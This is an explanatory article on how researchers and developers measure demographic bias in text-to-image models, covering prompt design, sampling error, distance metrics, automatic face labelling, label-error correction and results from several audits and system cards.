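# Measuring social bias in text-to-image models

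## What is measured when an image generator is tested for bias

A text-to-image model is a machine learning system that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney popularized these systems in 2022, and companies have since built them into chatbots and design software. Research on social bias in these models examines the apparent sex, age, skin tone and ethnicity of the people in the pictures, and how the pictures present them.

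Researchers use "bias" to mean several things. Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, reviewed 36 papers and found that 32 dealt with gender, 23 of those with occupations. Only six of the 36 dealt with geography and culture. Some of the papers called a model biased if it showed mostly one sex for the prompt "a person". Others called it biased if it over-represented one sex in an occupation, drew one group with lower image quality, or produced sexualised pictures of some groups more than others. Two papers can therefore both report gender bias in the same model while measuring unrelated properties.

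Wan and colleagues divide the harms into representational ones, where pictures spread stereotypes or leave a group out, and allocational ones, where somebody loses a job, a service or their liberty. As an example of allocational harm, they describe police sketches, where a model that tends to draw criminals with dark skin could contribute to a false conviction. Experiments lend some support to the concern about stereotypes. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) showed participants images from the older open model Stable Diffusion XL and from a version adjusted to be more inclusive. Compared with people who saw no generated images, participants were more biased on three of four questions after seeing the unadjusted images and less biased on all four after seeing the inclusive ones.

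There is also some evidence that generated faces affect how people judge real candidates. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) reports a hiring experiment in which 570 US adults assessed the same twelve test candidates, whose profiles carried photographs of real people. Participants who also saw profiles with AI-generated faces mixed in chose the twelve for interview 72.5% of the time, compared with 77.4% for participants who saw only real faces. Earlier raters had found the generated faces unusually attractive (5.75 on a seven-point scale, against 2.99 for the real ones), so the drop may not occur with the faces that image generators ordinarily produce.

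### From prompt to picture

Most current models work in three stages, as described in the survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026). A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. A second network, guided by the embedding, reshapes random noise into a compressed version of an image. A decoder then expands that version into pixels. The survey identifies possible sources of skew in all three stages: the encoder may associate "doctor" with male terms, the second network may exaggerate the most common pairings in its training data, and the compression may lose details of faces and skin tones that were rare in that data.

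The noise depends on a random seed, a number that the software draws afresh for each run unless the user fixes it. The same prompt with the same seed and settings normally reproduces the same picture. A new seed gives new noise, which may produce a different person in a different room. Each prompt therefore has a distribution of possible pictures, and each seed draws one of them. A single picture reveals almost nothing about that distribution. *DefaultShift* (2026), a study of models modified to run faster, illustrates this with colours. Each image is plausible by itself, and the concentration on a few colours shows only across repeated samples. Likewise, one picture of a man in a white coat is a good response to "a photo of a doctor", but a hundred such pictures from different seeds would show that the model favours men for that prompt.

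Any description of reasonable length omits much of what a picture has to show, a problem that Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) call under-specification in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*. The phrase "a boss addressing workers" does not give the boss's sex, for example, but a photograph of the boss's face will usually suggest one. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) studies how models fill in such details, using prompts that deliberately leave open attributes such as gender, age, ethnicity, hair colour, the number of people and the time of day. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that when the prompt gives no guidance, a model is likely to fall back on correlations in its training data. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls the result "attribute hallucination" and distinguishes it from failing to draw something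 the prompt requested.

Hutchinson and colleagues describe two ways a model can handle an open prompt. It can keep the picture as vague as the words, with a stick figure or a person seen from behind, or it can return a set of pictures that covers the range of readings, so that "a boss" yields many different people. A researcher who counts the people across a set of images is in effect judging the model by the second approach.

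Text other than the user's prompt may also affect the images. Some image generators contain a language model that receives standing instructions, called a system prompt. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) examines how the system prompt shapes demographic bias in these models. A test of such a product measures the combined effect of the instructions and the network.

Wording matters too, even when no word refers to sex. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, ran four near-synonyms 400 times each through two commercial models, adding only the word "photorealistic", and had software label the faces. These are the shares labelled as men:

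| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Researchers call a prompt neutral if it specifies a person but not the attribute under study. All four of these prompts are neutral. The term describes only the wording of the prompt, so a neutral prompt can still produce biased images.

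### Three questions about one set of images

Bias studies measure three things and often mix them: who appears by default, whether a model follows an explicit request, and whether it depicts people in a demeaning or stereotyped way. A set of images for "a photo of a doctor" can be used to separate them. *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?* (2026) used a similar prompt, "Please generate a photo of a/an {occupation}", with ten models and 52 occupations, including doctor, and collected 160 images per occupation from each model.

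Suppose a model returns 160 images for the prompt "a photo of a doctor", and viewers read 144 of them (90%) as men. That share describes the model's default, but not what happens when a user types "a photo of a woman doctor". If all 160 new images show women, one extra word is enough to override the default. If only 90 do, the model is also failing at its basic task of following the prompt, and it does so more for one group of users than another.

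*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this. For "a mover helping with relocation" the open model Qwen-Image drew a man, and for "a woman mover helping with relocation" it still drew a man in every image the team sampled. The benchmark contains 1,831 scenes, each with a neutral prompt, a prompt that adds the stereotypical attribute and a prompt that adds the opposite one. Requests in line with the stereotype succeeded in 72.0% of images and requests against it in 48.1%. In scenes where all three neutral images had shown the stereotype, the figures were 97% and 54%; where none had, both were about 38%. At least in this model, a strong default goes with trouble overriding it, but a weak default doesn't mean that requests will succeed. The team chose the 1,831 scenes from 4,705 candidates because Qwen-Image already leaned towards the stereotype in them, so the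 rates describe only those scenes.

Depiction can be biased even when a model splits its doctors evenly by sex and follows every request, for example if it draws the women younger or more glamorous than the men. Alvero and colleagues measured one such difference, in attractiveness, by asking 27 models for people in eight occupations, including doctors, with a sex and an ethnic or national group named in the prompt. On both of their main automatic measures of attractiveness, faces requested as White scored higher than faces requested as Black or Nigerian in every model. The measuring software might favour white faces, so the team also ran it on photographs of real people. On one measure, the White–Black gap was 0.23 standardised units among the photographs and 0.61 among the generated faces, a difference that a constant preference in the software could not explain.

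Other studies look for plainer forms of disrespect. In *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023), a study of pictures of people who are not cisgender, annotators recorded whether an image looked like a cartoon, whether it clearly showed a face, and how much nudity it implied. Each code is based on an argument about harm; cartoons, for example, may feed the belief that such identities are not real.

### Attributes that viewers perceive

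A living person has an age and a gender identity whatever a photograph suggests, but a label for a generated face can only record how an onlooker perceives it, much as people call the *Venus of Milo* female although she is marble. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, which tested face-analysis software on synthetic portraits. When software labels the face, the label is a prediction of what a casual observer would report. *Stable Bias*, by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, raises the same difficulty for text-to-image models, because the usual definitions of diversity rest on social categories of living people, and invented people have no inherent gender or ethnicity.

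A generated face belongs to no real person, so there is no correct answer to check its label against. The most one can ask is that the label be reproducible, and Balakrishnan and colleagues found that their observers' labels were consistent with one another.

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of eight models, reports that generated teenagers and young adults often look alike, and that some models' faces for "Indian" closely resemble their faces for "Latino". It attributes most of its classifier's errors to the images rather than to the classifier itself. That judgment is based on visual inspection, and when the only other evidence is the word in the prompt, it is hard to tell whether the image or the classifier is wrong.

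Other attributes are barely visible in images. Dai and colleagues found that for sexual orientation, disability, nationality and socioeconomic status, their automatic judges seldom detected either the stereotype or its opposite, even when the prompt named it. A low rate of stereotyped images in these categories is therefore not evidence that the image generator avoids the stereotype. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), the labelling model had the option "nonbinary" for 5,675,715 depicted people and used it 332 times. Nonbinary people have no single look, so that count is weak evidence of whom the images represent.

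### Bias as a skew, fairness as a judgement

Smith and colleagues use "bias" only to describe a measured skew in a model's output. For them, "fairness" requires a target, such as equal shares, and calling a model fair also requires a rule for how far from the target is acceptable. They say most of the literature sets no such limit.

The distinction between description and moral judgement is useful but not always clear. Saying that 90% of the doctors look like men is pure description, while saying that the model is skewed towards men compares that figure with another, usually 50%. Some of these comparisons involve no moral claim. One study in the survey by Smith and colleagues found about 10% women in images for "engineer" where the training data had 25%, which is amplification whatever the right share may be. *DefaultShift* compares sped-up models with a reference model and finds that one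 of them, Turbo, shifted perceived gender further in the biased direction on occupation prompts, while two others showed no clear change. That result does not depend on the reference model being fair.

Judging a model unfair requires a baseline that somebody will defend as the right one. The imagined model, which draws 90% of its doctors as men, is 40 points above an even split between the sexes and 30 points above a workforce in which 60% of doctors are men. A model that drew exactly 60% men would match the workforce but fail the test of parity. Smith and colleagues complain that studies seldom argue for the target they use.

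### The chain of measurement

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a scheme from the social sciences for measuring contested concepts. Researchers narrow a broad concept to an explicit definition, build instruments that fit the definition, and apply them to obtain measurements. This separates disputes over the definition from disputes over the instrument. For example, "gender bias" might be defined as "the share of doctors that viewers read as men under a neutral prompt", and a critic could reject that definition while accepting every count made under it. A bias audit then proceeds through prompts, images, labels, a statistic, a baseline and a verdict, and different errors can enter at each step.

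A prompt's wording may act as a proxy for the attribute being measured. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) used Midjourney to illustrate 67 occupations without stating a sex. Midjourney drew men in 82.1% of the images when the prompt named the occupation and in 65.7% when it described the role instead. The samples are small, with one image per prompt, but an audit that used only one prompt style would have reported that style's figure as the model's default.

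**Images.** Results vary by chance because each image depends on a random seed. For a true share *p* and *n* independent images, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If 80% of the doctors a model generates are men, the margin is about 18 points either way with 20 images and 6 points with 160. Technical settings may also matter, and *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) studies them as a separate cause of bias, with "lawyer" on Stable Diffusion 2.1 as one of its cases. Generating more images does not correct for refusals. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned nothing for 21.2% of Dai and colleagues' neutral prompts, mostly ones about race, religion and profession, so its score covers only the prompts that produced images.

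A classifier or human rater may mislabel a face, or measure something other than the intended attribute. Balestri noticed that the women in his images often wore blush, which shifted their measured skin tone towards the darker end of the scale.

**Statistic.** The same labels can yield very different summaries. Dai and colleagues had two vision-language models judge the same neutral images from Qwen-Image. One labelled 52.5% as showing the stereotype and 5.4% as showing its opposite. The other labelled 37.0% and 3.5% that way, and answered "neither" far more often. When the "neither" images are dropped, the stereotype's share is 91% under both judges. *How I Met Your Bias* discards images without a clear "yes" or "no", which is reasonable, but its percentages aren't comparable with ones that include unclear images.

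Pooling results can also mislead. Balestri's two models together produced 61.5% women, which looks mild, but one model produced 93.7% and the other 29.4%. *GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, 2026) merges all of a prompt's portraits into one composite face, and software labelled only six of its 40 composites as women. Because a composite tends to resemble the majority of its portraits, six in 40 is a count of prompts, not the share of women in the images.

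The population used as a baseline may not match the prompt. "A photo of a doctor" names no country, so comparing the generated images with US employment figures assumes that the doctor works in the US.

**Verdict.** A gap counts as a failure only once someone has set how large a gap is acceptable. Smith and colleagues cite an audit that set the limit at five percentage points from US workforce figures, and only 8 of 43 occupations fell within it. A limit that narrow requires the earlier steps to be very precise. With 160 images per occupation, the margin of error in the example above is already wider than five points, and reducing it to two points takes about 1,500 images.

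## Counting who appears when the prompt does not say

The most common kind of bias study measures a model's default. The researcher writes neutral prompts, generates many images for each, labels the people in the images and compares the resulting shares with a baseline. Suppose a model generates 100 images for "a photo of an engineer", each from a new seed, and viewers perceive 20 of the engineers as women and 80 as men. If the baseline is parity, the share of women is 30 percentage points too low.

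A subtraction is enough when there are two groups, but with seven ethnic groups or ten skin tones, the researcher needs a single number for the distance between the distribution in the images and the baseline distribution. Three formulas are common. In each, *k* is the number of groups, *p*ᵢ is the share of images that show group *i*, and *q*ᵢ is that group's share in the baseline.

Mean absolute deviation from parity = (1/*k*) × Σ |*p*ᵢ − 1/*k*|

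Total variation distance = ½ × Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

Normalised entropy = −(Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ) / log *k*

For the engineers, the total variation distance from parity is ½ × (|0.20 − 0.50| + |0.80 − 0.50|) = 0.30. This is the share of images that would have to show someone from a different group for the set to match the baseline. Here, 30 of the 80 men would have to be women.

The mean absolute deviation is also 0.30 in this case, but only because there are two groups. With *k* groups, its maximum is 2(*k* − 1)/*k*², which a model reaches by putting everyone in one group. That is 0.50 for two sexes and 0.18 for ten skin tones, so a deviation of 0.17 is moderate for sex and nearly the worst possible for skin tone. Multiplying the deviation by *k*/2 gives the total variation distance.

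Entropy measures how evenly the images spread over the groups, from 0 when everyone belongs to one group to 1 at parity. The engineers are more than half the maximum distance from parity, yet their score of 0.72 sounds fairly balanced. A 40–60 split scores 0.97. Entropy also can't use a baseline other than parity. None of the three measures shows the direction of a skew from parity, because 80 women and 20 men would produce the same numbers, so readers also need the shares.

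### How many images are enough

The simple margin of error works badly for small samples and for shares near 0 or 100%. If none of ten images shows a woman, it gives a margin of zero, even though ten images are too few to establish that the model never draws women. The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true share instead of the observed share. It contains every possible true share that lies within 1.96 of these standard errors of the observed share.

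Suppose a sample has 2 women in 10 images, a share of 20%. If the true share were 50%, the standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5/10) = 0.158, and chance could easily move the result by 31 points. The observed share is 30 points from parity, so the interval, about 6% to 51%, includes parity. With 20 women in 100 images, the standard error at parity is 5 points, and chance would rarely move the result by more than 10. The interval is then about 13% to 29%. Both samples have a distance of 0.30 from parity, but the smaller one is not enough to rule parity out.

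Small samples can also inflate a distance averaged over many prompts, because distances can't be negative and chance deviations therefore don't cancel out. A balanced model would show an average distance from parity of about 0.12 with ten images per prompt and 0.04 with 100, so a study with few images per prompt will find some "bias" in any model. These calculations assume that every label is correct, and classifier error adds to the uncertainty.

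### Early designs

In *DALL-Eval*, Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022) built their prompts from the template "G who works as a/an P". G was "a man", "a woman" or "a person", and P was one of 83 professions. Three further prompts named no profession, bringing the total to 252, and the team generated nine images for each prompt. A vision-language model labelled each figure as male or female. Other software corrected for lighting and then estimated skin tone on the Monk scale, which has ten steps from light to dark.

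The 2023 version of the paper gives results for three models that are now outdated. The team scored sex from −1 (all male) to +1 (all female), and the table converts the scores for the "a person" prompts into shares of women.

| Model | Women | Mean absolute deviation, sex (maximum 0.50) | Mean absolute deviation, skin tone (maximum 0.18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| minDALL-E | 38% | 0.198 | 0.169 |
| Karlo | 39% | 0.355 | 0.171 |
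| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 29% | 0.362 | 0.170 |

Karlo and minDALL-E generated almost the same share of women overall, but Karlo's deviation is much larger. All nine engineers Karlo generated were men, and all nine library assistants were women. These opposite skews cancel in the overall share but not in the deviation, which is evidently averaged over professions, since Karlo's overall share alone would give a deviation of only 0.11. A pooled share of women is therefore a poor summary of occupational stereotyping.

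With nine images per prompt, a perfectly balanced model would average about 0.14 on the sex measure, so much of minDALL-E's 0.198 could be due to chance. The other two models scored well above that average. The results for single professions are weaker evidence. Finding no women among nine engineers is compatible with a true share of women of up to 30%. Cho and colleagues remark that minDALL-E tends to draw singers as men and Stable Diffusion as women, but the counts were three women in nine images and seven in nine, and neither count rules out an even split. The skin tone result is firmer because it recurs across professions. All three models' images were concentrated on tones 5 and 6, with very few people at either end of the scale.

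*DALL-Eval* avoided racial categories because inferring race from appearance is unreliable, but it still classified every figure as male or female. *Stable Bias* (2023), by Luccioni and colleagues, tried to avoid assigning identities at all by comparing sets of generated images directly. The team varied the words for gender and ethnicity in some prompts and the profession in others. Software grouped the images by visual similarity, and the team examined how the images for each profession spread across the groups.

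Suppose that 60% of a model's images for "CEO" fall into one group, but only 20% of its images for "cleaner" do. The model draws different people for the two prompts, and the total variation distance between the two sets measures how different they are without anyone having to assign the people an ethnicity. Describing who is in the group, however, still requires the same perceived categories.

A test that only compares prompts with one another can also miss a skew they all share. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) compared high-income roles, such as doctor and scientist, with low-income ones, such as janitor and farmer. The open model Flux-1 showed little racial difference between the two sets because it drew mostly white people for both.

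### Two commercial models in 2026

Balestri's audit, whose counts of men and women appeared in the previous section, applied the standard design to four near-synonyms for "a person". Balestri generated 3,200 images in all with Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, using the versions available through their commercial programming interfaces on 28 January 2026. The audit used default settings and no fixed seeds, and kept every image. DeepFace, an open-source face-analysis program, found a face in each one and labelled its sex, race and age.

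The two models had opposite defaults for sex but nearly the same default for race. DeepFace labelled 95.9% of Gemini's faces and 96.9% of GPT's as white. It labelled the other 65 Gemini faces as Latino or Middle Eastern, and none as Black or Asian. It labelled the other 50 GPT faces as Black (38), Latino (six) or Asian (six). If the labels are right, zero Black faces in 1,600 images puts Gemini's true rate of Black faces for this mix of prompts below about 0.24%.

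The audit also measured skin colour directly, after correcting for lighting. It mapped the result to several scales, including the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types from the palest (I) to the darkest (VI).

| Prompt | GPT: mean age | GPT: types I–II | Gemini: mean age | Gemini: types I–II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a human being | 33.7 | 89% | 24.1 | 69% |
| a person | 31.2 | 94% | 28.1 | 28% |
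| an individual | 32.9 | 90% | 25.3 | 51% |
| someone | 29.0 | 93% | 28.5 | 69% |

GPT drew very light skin whatever the wording. Gemini's skin tones varied much more, and for "a person" most of its faces were type III. The race labels barely reflect this difference because they are almost uniformly white for both models. The race labels and skin measurements also conflict on particular faces. GPT produced no images of types V or VI and only about four of type IV, so at least 34 of its 38 faces that DeepFace labelled Black had measured skin of type III or lighter. Gemini produced about 33 images of types V and VI, none of which DeepFace labelled Black. Race and skin colour differ, but a gap this wide suggests that at least one instrument performs poorly on the few non-white faces. The finding that both models default to white people depends much less on those cases.

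Balestri also reports that the models drew women with darker skin than men, and suggests make-up as part of the reason. The prompt averages offer mixed support. Gemini drew more women and darker skin than GPT, so pooling the two models would produce this association even if neither model drew women with darker skin than men. Within GPT, the prompt with the most women, "someone", had the lightest average on the Monk scale (3.42), and "an individual", with 92% men, had the darkest (3.85). The link between gender and age was also inconsistent, since GPT drew older faces for the prompts that produced more men, while Gemini drew younger ones.

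The most useful result is that GPT's share of men varied with the wording of the prompt, from 99.2% for "a human being" to 27.5% for "someone". With 400 images per prompt, chance accounts for at most five points of that difference. GPT's pooled figure of 70.6% men has a margin of error of about two points, but only for this exact mix of four prompts. As an estimate for ordinary English words meaning "person", it rests on a sample of four wordings, so its standard error is about 16 points and the data can't establish that GPT favours men across such words in general. Reducing that error would require testing more wordings rather than generating more images from the same four prompts.

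The prompt's wording also changes the summary statistics. GPT's pooled share is 0.21 from parity, but the average distance across its four prompts is 0.32, because "someone" skews in the opposite direction from the other three and partly offsets them in the pooled share. For Gemini, both calculations give 0.44 because all four prompts produce mostly women.

The audit cannot explain the opposite defaults because it could cover only each product's inputs and outputs. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for male-dominated training data and that GPT may follow its data more closely. Both explanations fit the counts, but so would many others.

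### Instructions and filters around the model

A commercial image generator contains more than the network that draws the picture. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety document released with a new image generator in ChatGPT, describes several layers. The chat model may refuse a request before any drawing starts. Filters then check the prompt, and others check the finished image. The older DALL-E 3 was a separate tool that the chat model never called for some prompts, so OpenAI rescaled the DALL-E 3 shares to add up to 100%. Users can also change the defaults through personalisation settings.

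Newer products add steps that affect the content more directly. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web and develop a basic prompt into a planned picture before drawing it. If the plan for "a doctor" specifies a woman of about fifty, the drawing network receives an explicit prompt even though the user typed a neutral one. An outside audit would record the result as the model's default. That is the right measure of what users see, but it doesn't reveal which component caused the skew. The same network may also behave differently in a consumer app and through a programming interface if the surrounding instructions differ.

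*Aligned but Stereotypical?* isolates the effect of the system prompt by changing it and keeping everything else constant. The team used 1,024 prompts at four levels of detail: an occupation alone, an occupation with an attribute, an occupation with an attribute and an activity, and a long description written by a language model. They generated ten images per prompt with eight open models, and a VLM judge (a vision-language model that answers questions about the images) labelled sex, age, ethnicity and appearance. The scoring left out any attribute stated in the prompt. Each score runs from 0, when all categories have equal shares, to 1, when everyone is in one category.

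The four models that use a language model to interpret the prompt were more skewed than the other four at every level of detail. The language model may not be the cause, because the two groups also differ in size, training data and design. Removing the system prompt from a single model is a better test. The team did this with two of the models, Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5. It also tried its own method, FairPro, which has the language model check each prompt for stereotypes it might trigger and write new instructions for that prompt.

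| Model and score | Standard system prompt | No system prompt | FairPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, all attributes | 0.902 | 0.890 | 0.844 |
| Qwen-Image, sex | 0.925 | 0.917 | 0.816 |
| SANA 1.5, all attributes | 0.876 | 0.867 | 0.790 |
| SANA 1.5, sex | 0.906 | 0.916 | 0.771 |

Removing the system prompt lowered the overall scores by about 0.01, though SANA's score for sex rose slightly. The standard instructions therefore explain very little of the skew in these two models. New instructions written for each prompt reduced the skew noticeably more, so a system prompt can influence who appears. But a fixed instruction to be fair increased the skew on prompts that named only an occupation, raising the score from 0.859 to 0.880 for Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 for SANA.

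The paper's stronger evidence for the system prompt's role comes from inside the models. When the team decoded the internal representation of a neutral prompt back into words, the result often contained gendered terms, which became much rarer without the system prompt. But removing the system prompt barely changed the images, which suggests that the drawing network has strong defaults too. The decoded text and the images agreed on demographic attributes 64% of the time, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement chance would produce. For example, two unrelated sets of labels that were each 80% male would agree 68% of the time.

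The scores make the images seem more skewed than they are. The study has three gender categories and uses equal shares as its reference. If that means a third each, a model that split every prompt evenly between men and women would still score 0.5. Samples of ten images raise the scores further. Neither problem much affects the comparison between instructions, since every setting has the same categories and number of images. But a score of 0.9 does not mean that a model is 90% of the way from a reasonable mix to complete uniformity.

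### What developers measure themselves

Developers can test their models before release and with access to every layer. Google's technical report *Imagen 3* (2024) gives demographic results for the image generator of the same name. Google's classifiers sorted the figures generated from generic prompts for people into two age groups (up to 30, and over 30), two gender categories (masculine and feminine) and four bands of the Monk skin tone scale. They labelled 62.5% of Imagen 3's figures masculine, compared with 67.3% for its predecessor, Imagen 2. For both models, more than 60% of the figures fell into the lightest band, tones 1 to 3.

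Google also counted the prompts with homogeneous outputs, where every image fell into the same category. For gender, the proportion fell from 50.0% of prompts in Imagen 2 to 15.5% in Imagen 3, a much larger improvement than the overall shares suggest. Google used this measure because opposite stereotypes can cancel out in the overall shares, as they did in Karlo. A model could draw only women as nurses and only men as doctors, and still look balanced if the prompt set had equal numbers of both stereotypes.

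But the measure depends heavily on the number of images per prompt. If a model draws 5% women for a prompt, a set of four images will show only men 81% of the time, a set of 20 will 36% of the time, and a set of 100 less than 1% of the time. Google's report compares its two models but does not state the number of images per prompt for this test, so nobody can compare the 15.5% with another developer's figure.

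A separate team at Google generated 100 images for each of 140 professions. Feminine faces made up 36% of those the classifier labeled with confidence, up from 30% for Imagen 2. The lightest skin band accounted for 59% of faces, down from 71%. The classifier labeled 86% of the feminine faces as under 35, compared with 60% of the masculine ones. Reporting sex and age separately would not have shown that difference.

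OpenAI published a similar comparison in March 2025. OpenAI tested under-specified prompts for individuals, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and for groups, such as three construction workers, and sampled each prompt 20 times. These are the results for individuals:

| Measure | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
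| Prompts that produced both sexes | 35% | 46% |
| Entropy, sex | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Entropy, race | 0.13 | 0.36 |

GPT-4o was more varied on every measure, but the bottom rows show a stronger skew than the top ones. A 79–21 split between men and women has an entropy of 0.74, but the reported figure is 0.27, so it must be an average over prompts that were each much more one-sided. If every prompt had a true share of 21% women, fewer than 1% of prompts would produce 20 men in a row, yet 54% of the actual prompts produced only one sex. The model mostly drew men for some descriptions and mostly women for others.

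The race figures have the opposite weakness, because one exception in 20 images is enough for a prompt to count as varied. In 85% of prompts, at least one of the 20 images showed a person of a different race from the rest, but the entropy of 0.36 shows that variety within a typical prompt was still limited. Groups were more mixed. Of the people in them, 44% were female, and every group prompt produced both sexes across its 20 images. OpenAI says that its figures don't imply a single correct balance and that its choices may not match the population of any particular region.

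OpenAI also tested for unwanted variety, using prompts such as "the founding fathers" for which it expected a uniform result. The people matched expectations in 97% of GPT-4o's images and 92% of DALL-E 3's. A developer that measured only diversity could improve its score with historically inaccurate images, which this second test detects.

OpenAI's more recent documents, the April 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and the September *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), report no shares by sex, age, race or skin tone. Both instead report how often the products show forbidden images in response to prompts designed to elicit them. For GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models that the September card covers, 1.09% of such prompts led to a forbidden image that the filters missed. The forbidden categories include sexual content, violence and hate, but a set of pictures in which every doctor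 is a white man would not normally fall under any of the categories.

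## Labelling the people in generated images by machine

Most of the shares in the previous section depend on labels that software assigned, because labelling thousands of images by hand is slow and expensive. Researchers use face classifiers, programs that match images with text, skin colour measurements and VLM judges. All of these methods make mistakes, and even one that labels most images correctly can give a misleading estimate of bias.

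### Face classifiers and CLIP

A face classifier first detects a face and crops the image to it. A neural network trained on labelled photographs then gives each category a score, and the highest score becomes the label. FairFace, which many audits use, does this for sex, age and race. It has only two categories for sex and no option for a face that could be either.

CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, turns an image and a text into embeddings and measures how similar they are. To label sex, a researcher compares the image with "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female" and chooses the more similar text. CLIP has no built-in categories, so researchers can add one by writing a new sentence. But CLIP compares the whole image with the text, so clothes and background may influence the label. The method also labels images with no people in them, because one of the two texts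 is always closer.

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, compared seven detectors with human labels. They gave three open models 100 prompts, such as "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer", and generated 20 images per prompt from each model, for a total of 6,000. Annotators could not assign a sex in 12.5% of the images, mostly because the picture showed nobody, several people or a person without a visible face.

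For each prompt, the team divided the difference between the numbers of men and women by their sum, then averaged the results over all prompts. This bias score is 0 if every prompt produces an even split and 1 if every prompt produces only one sex. Based on the human labels, the score was 0.752 for Stable Diffusion XL, 0.730 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.631 for Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. The last column of the table gives the range of each detector's errors across the three models, as a percentage of the true score.

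| Detector | Clear images kept | Unusable images removed | Men labelled correctly | Women labelled correctly | Error in bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 0% | 97.5% | 90.2% | −8.8% to −4.0% |
| CLIP-Prob | 19.1% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 94.3% | +8.8% to +27.0% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 66.2% | 45.1% | 96.5% | 37.4% | +4.7% to +13.8% |
| BLIP-2 | 63.7% | 38.3% | 98.8% | 88.3% | +3.4% to +5.9% |
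| Face++ (two models only) | 97.9% | 71.2% | 98.1% | 77.1% | −5.9% to +2.1% |
| MiVOLO | 98.9% | 15.0% | 98.8% | 81.4% | −2.9% to +0.9% |
| FairFace | 98.4% | 71.6% | 98.7% | 88.3% | −5.6% to +1.5% |

CLIP-Prob, which discards images that CLIP labels with less than 90% confidence, has the most accurate labels but the least accurate bias scores. It discarded four-fifths of the clear images, leaving only about three per prompt, and small samples inflate this kind of score (see the previous section). A perfectly balanced model would score about 0.19 on average with 18 images per prompt, but 0.50 with three. The filter also changed the ranking of the models, placing Dreamlike above Stable Diffusion 3.

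Plain CLIP has the opposite problem, because it removes no images. It assigns a sex even to the unusable ones, and these more or less arbitrary labels make the measured skew smaller. The errors fit this explanation. CLIP underestimated the bias of all three models, most for Stable Diffusion XL, which had the most unusable images (18.3%), and least for Stable Diffusion 3, which had the fewest (7.2%).

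MiVOLO's overall scores are close to the truth partly because its errors on different prompts offset one another. For Dreamlike, MiVOLO's overall score was only 2.9% too low, but its estimate for a typical prompt was off by the equivalent of about ten percentage points in the share of women. FairFace's typical error was about half that. A detector can therefore be good enough to give a model an overall score but still be unreliable for claims about individual prompts, such as those for nurses or judges.

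Lyu and colleagues also built their own detector, CLIP-Enhance. It removes images that lack a clear face or show a second prominent person, crops the rest to the main figure and labels them with CLIP. Its bias scores were within 1.3% of the truth for all three models. The team designed it after studying the other detectors' mistakes on the same 6,000 images, so it may be less accurate on new ones.

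### Correcting an estimate for label error

Suppose 20% of a model's images show women, and a detector labels 95% of women correctly but mislabels 20% of men as women. In 100 images, it labels 19 of the 20 women and 16 of the 80 men as women, for a total of 35%. The model appears to be 15 percentage points from parity when the true gap is 30.

If *a* is the share of women that the detector labels correctly and *f* is the share of men that it misreads as women, then:

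Reported share = *a* × true share + *f* × (1 − true share)

True share = (reported share − *f*) / (*a* − *f*)

Here, the correction gives (0.35 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.20, which is the true share.

The size of the error depends on the proportion of women in the images as well as on the detector. The same detector would report 20% women for a set that contained none, and 57.5% for a balanced set. Its estimate would be correct only for a set with 80% women, where in 100 images it would miss four women and label four men as women. An overall accuracy figure, such as 95%, is therefore not enough to work out the error in a bias estimate.

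Comparisons between models are more reliable. With this detector, each additional point in the true share adds 0.75 points to the reported share, so a true gap of 40 points between two models would appear as 30. The models stay in the same order as long as the error rates are the same for both.

The correction also makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by 0.75 widens the margin of error by a third, and the error rates are also estimates. If the 20% figure came from a test on 100 men, its margin of error would be about eight percentage points, and the corrected share could be from about 10% to 28%.

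For the detectors in the table, the formula often gives an error in the other direction. About 27% of the clear images in that study showed women, and at its measured error rates FairFace would label about 25% as women. It labels women as men much more often than it labels men as women, so it overstates the share of men unless women make up less than about 10% of the images.

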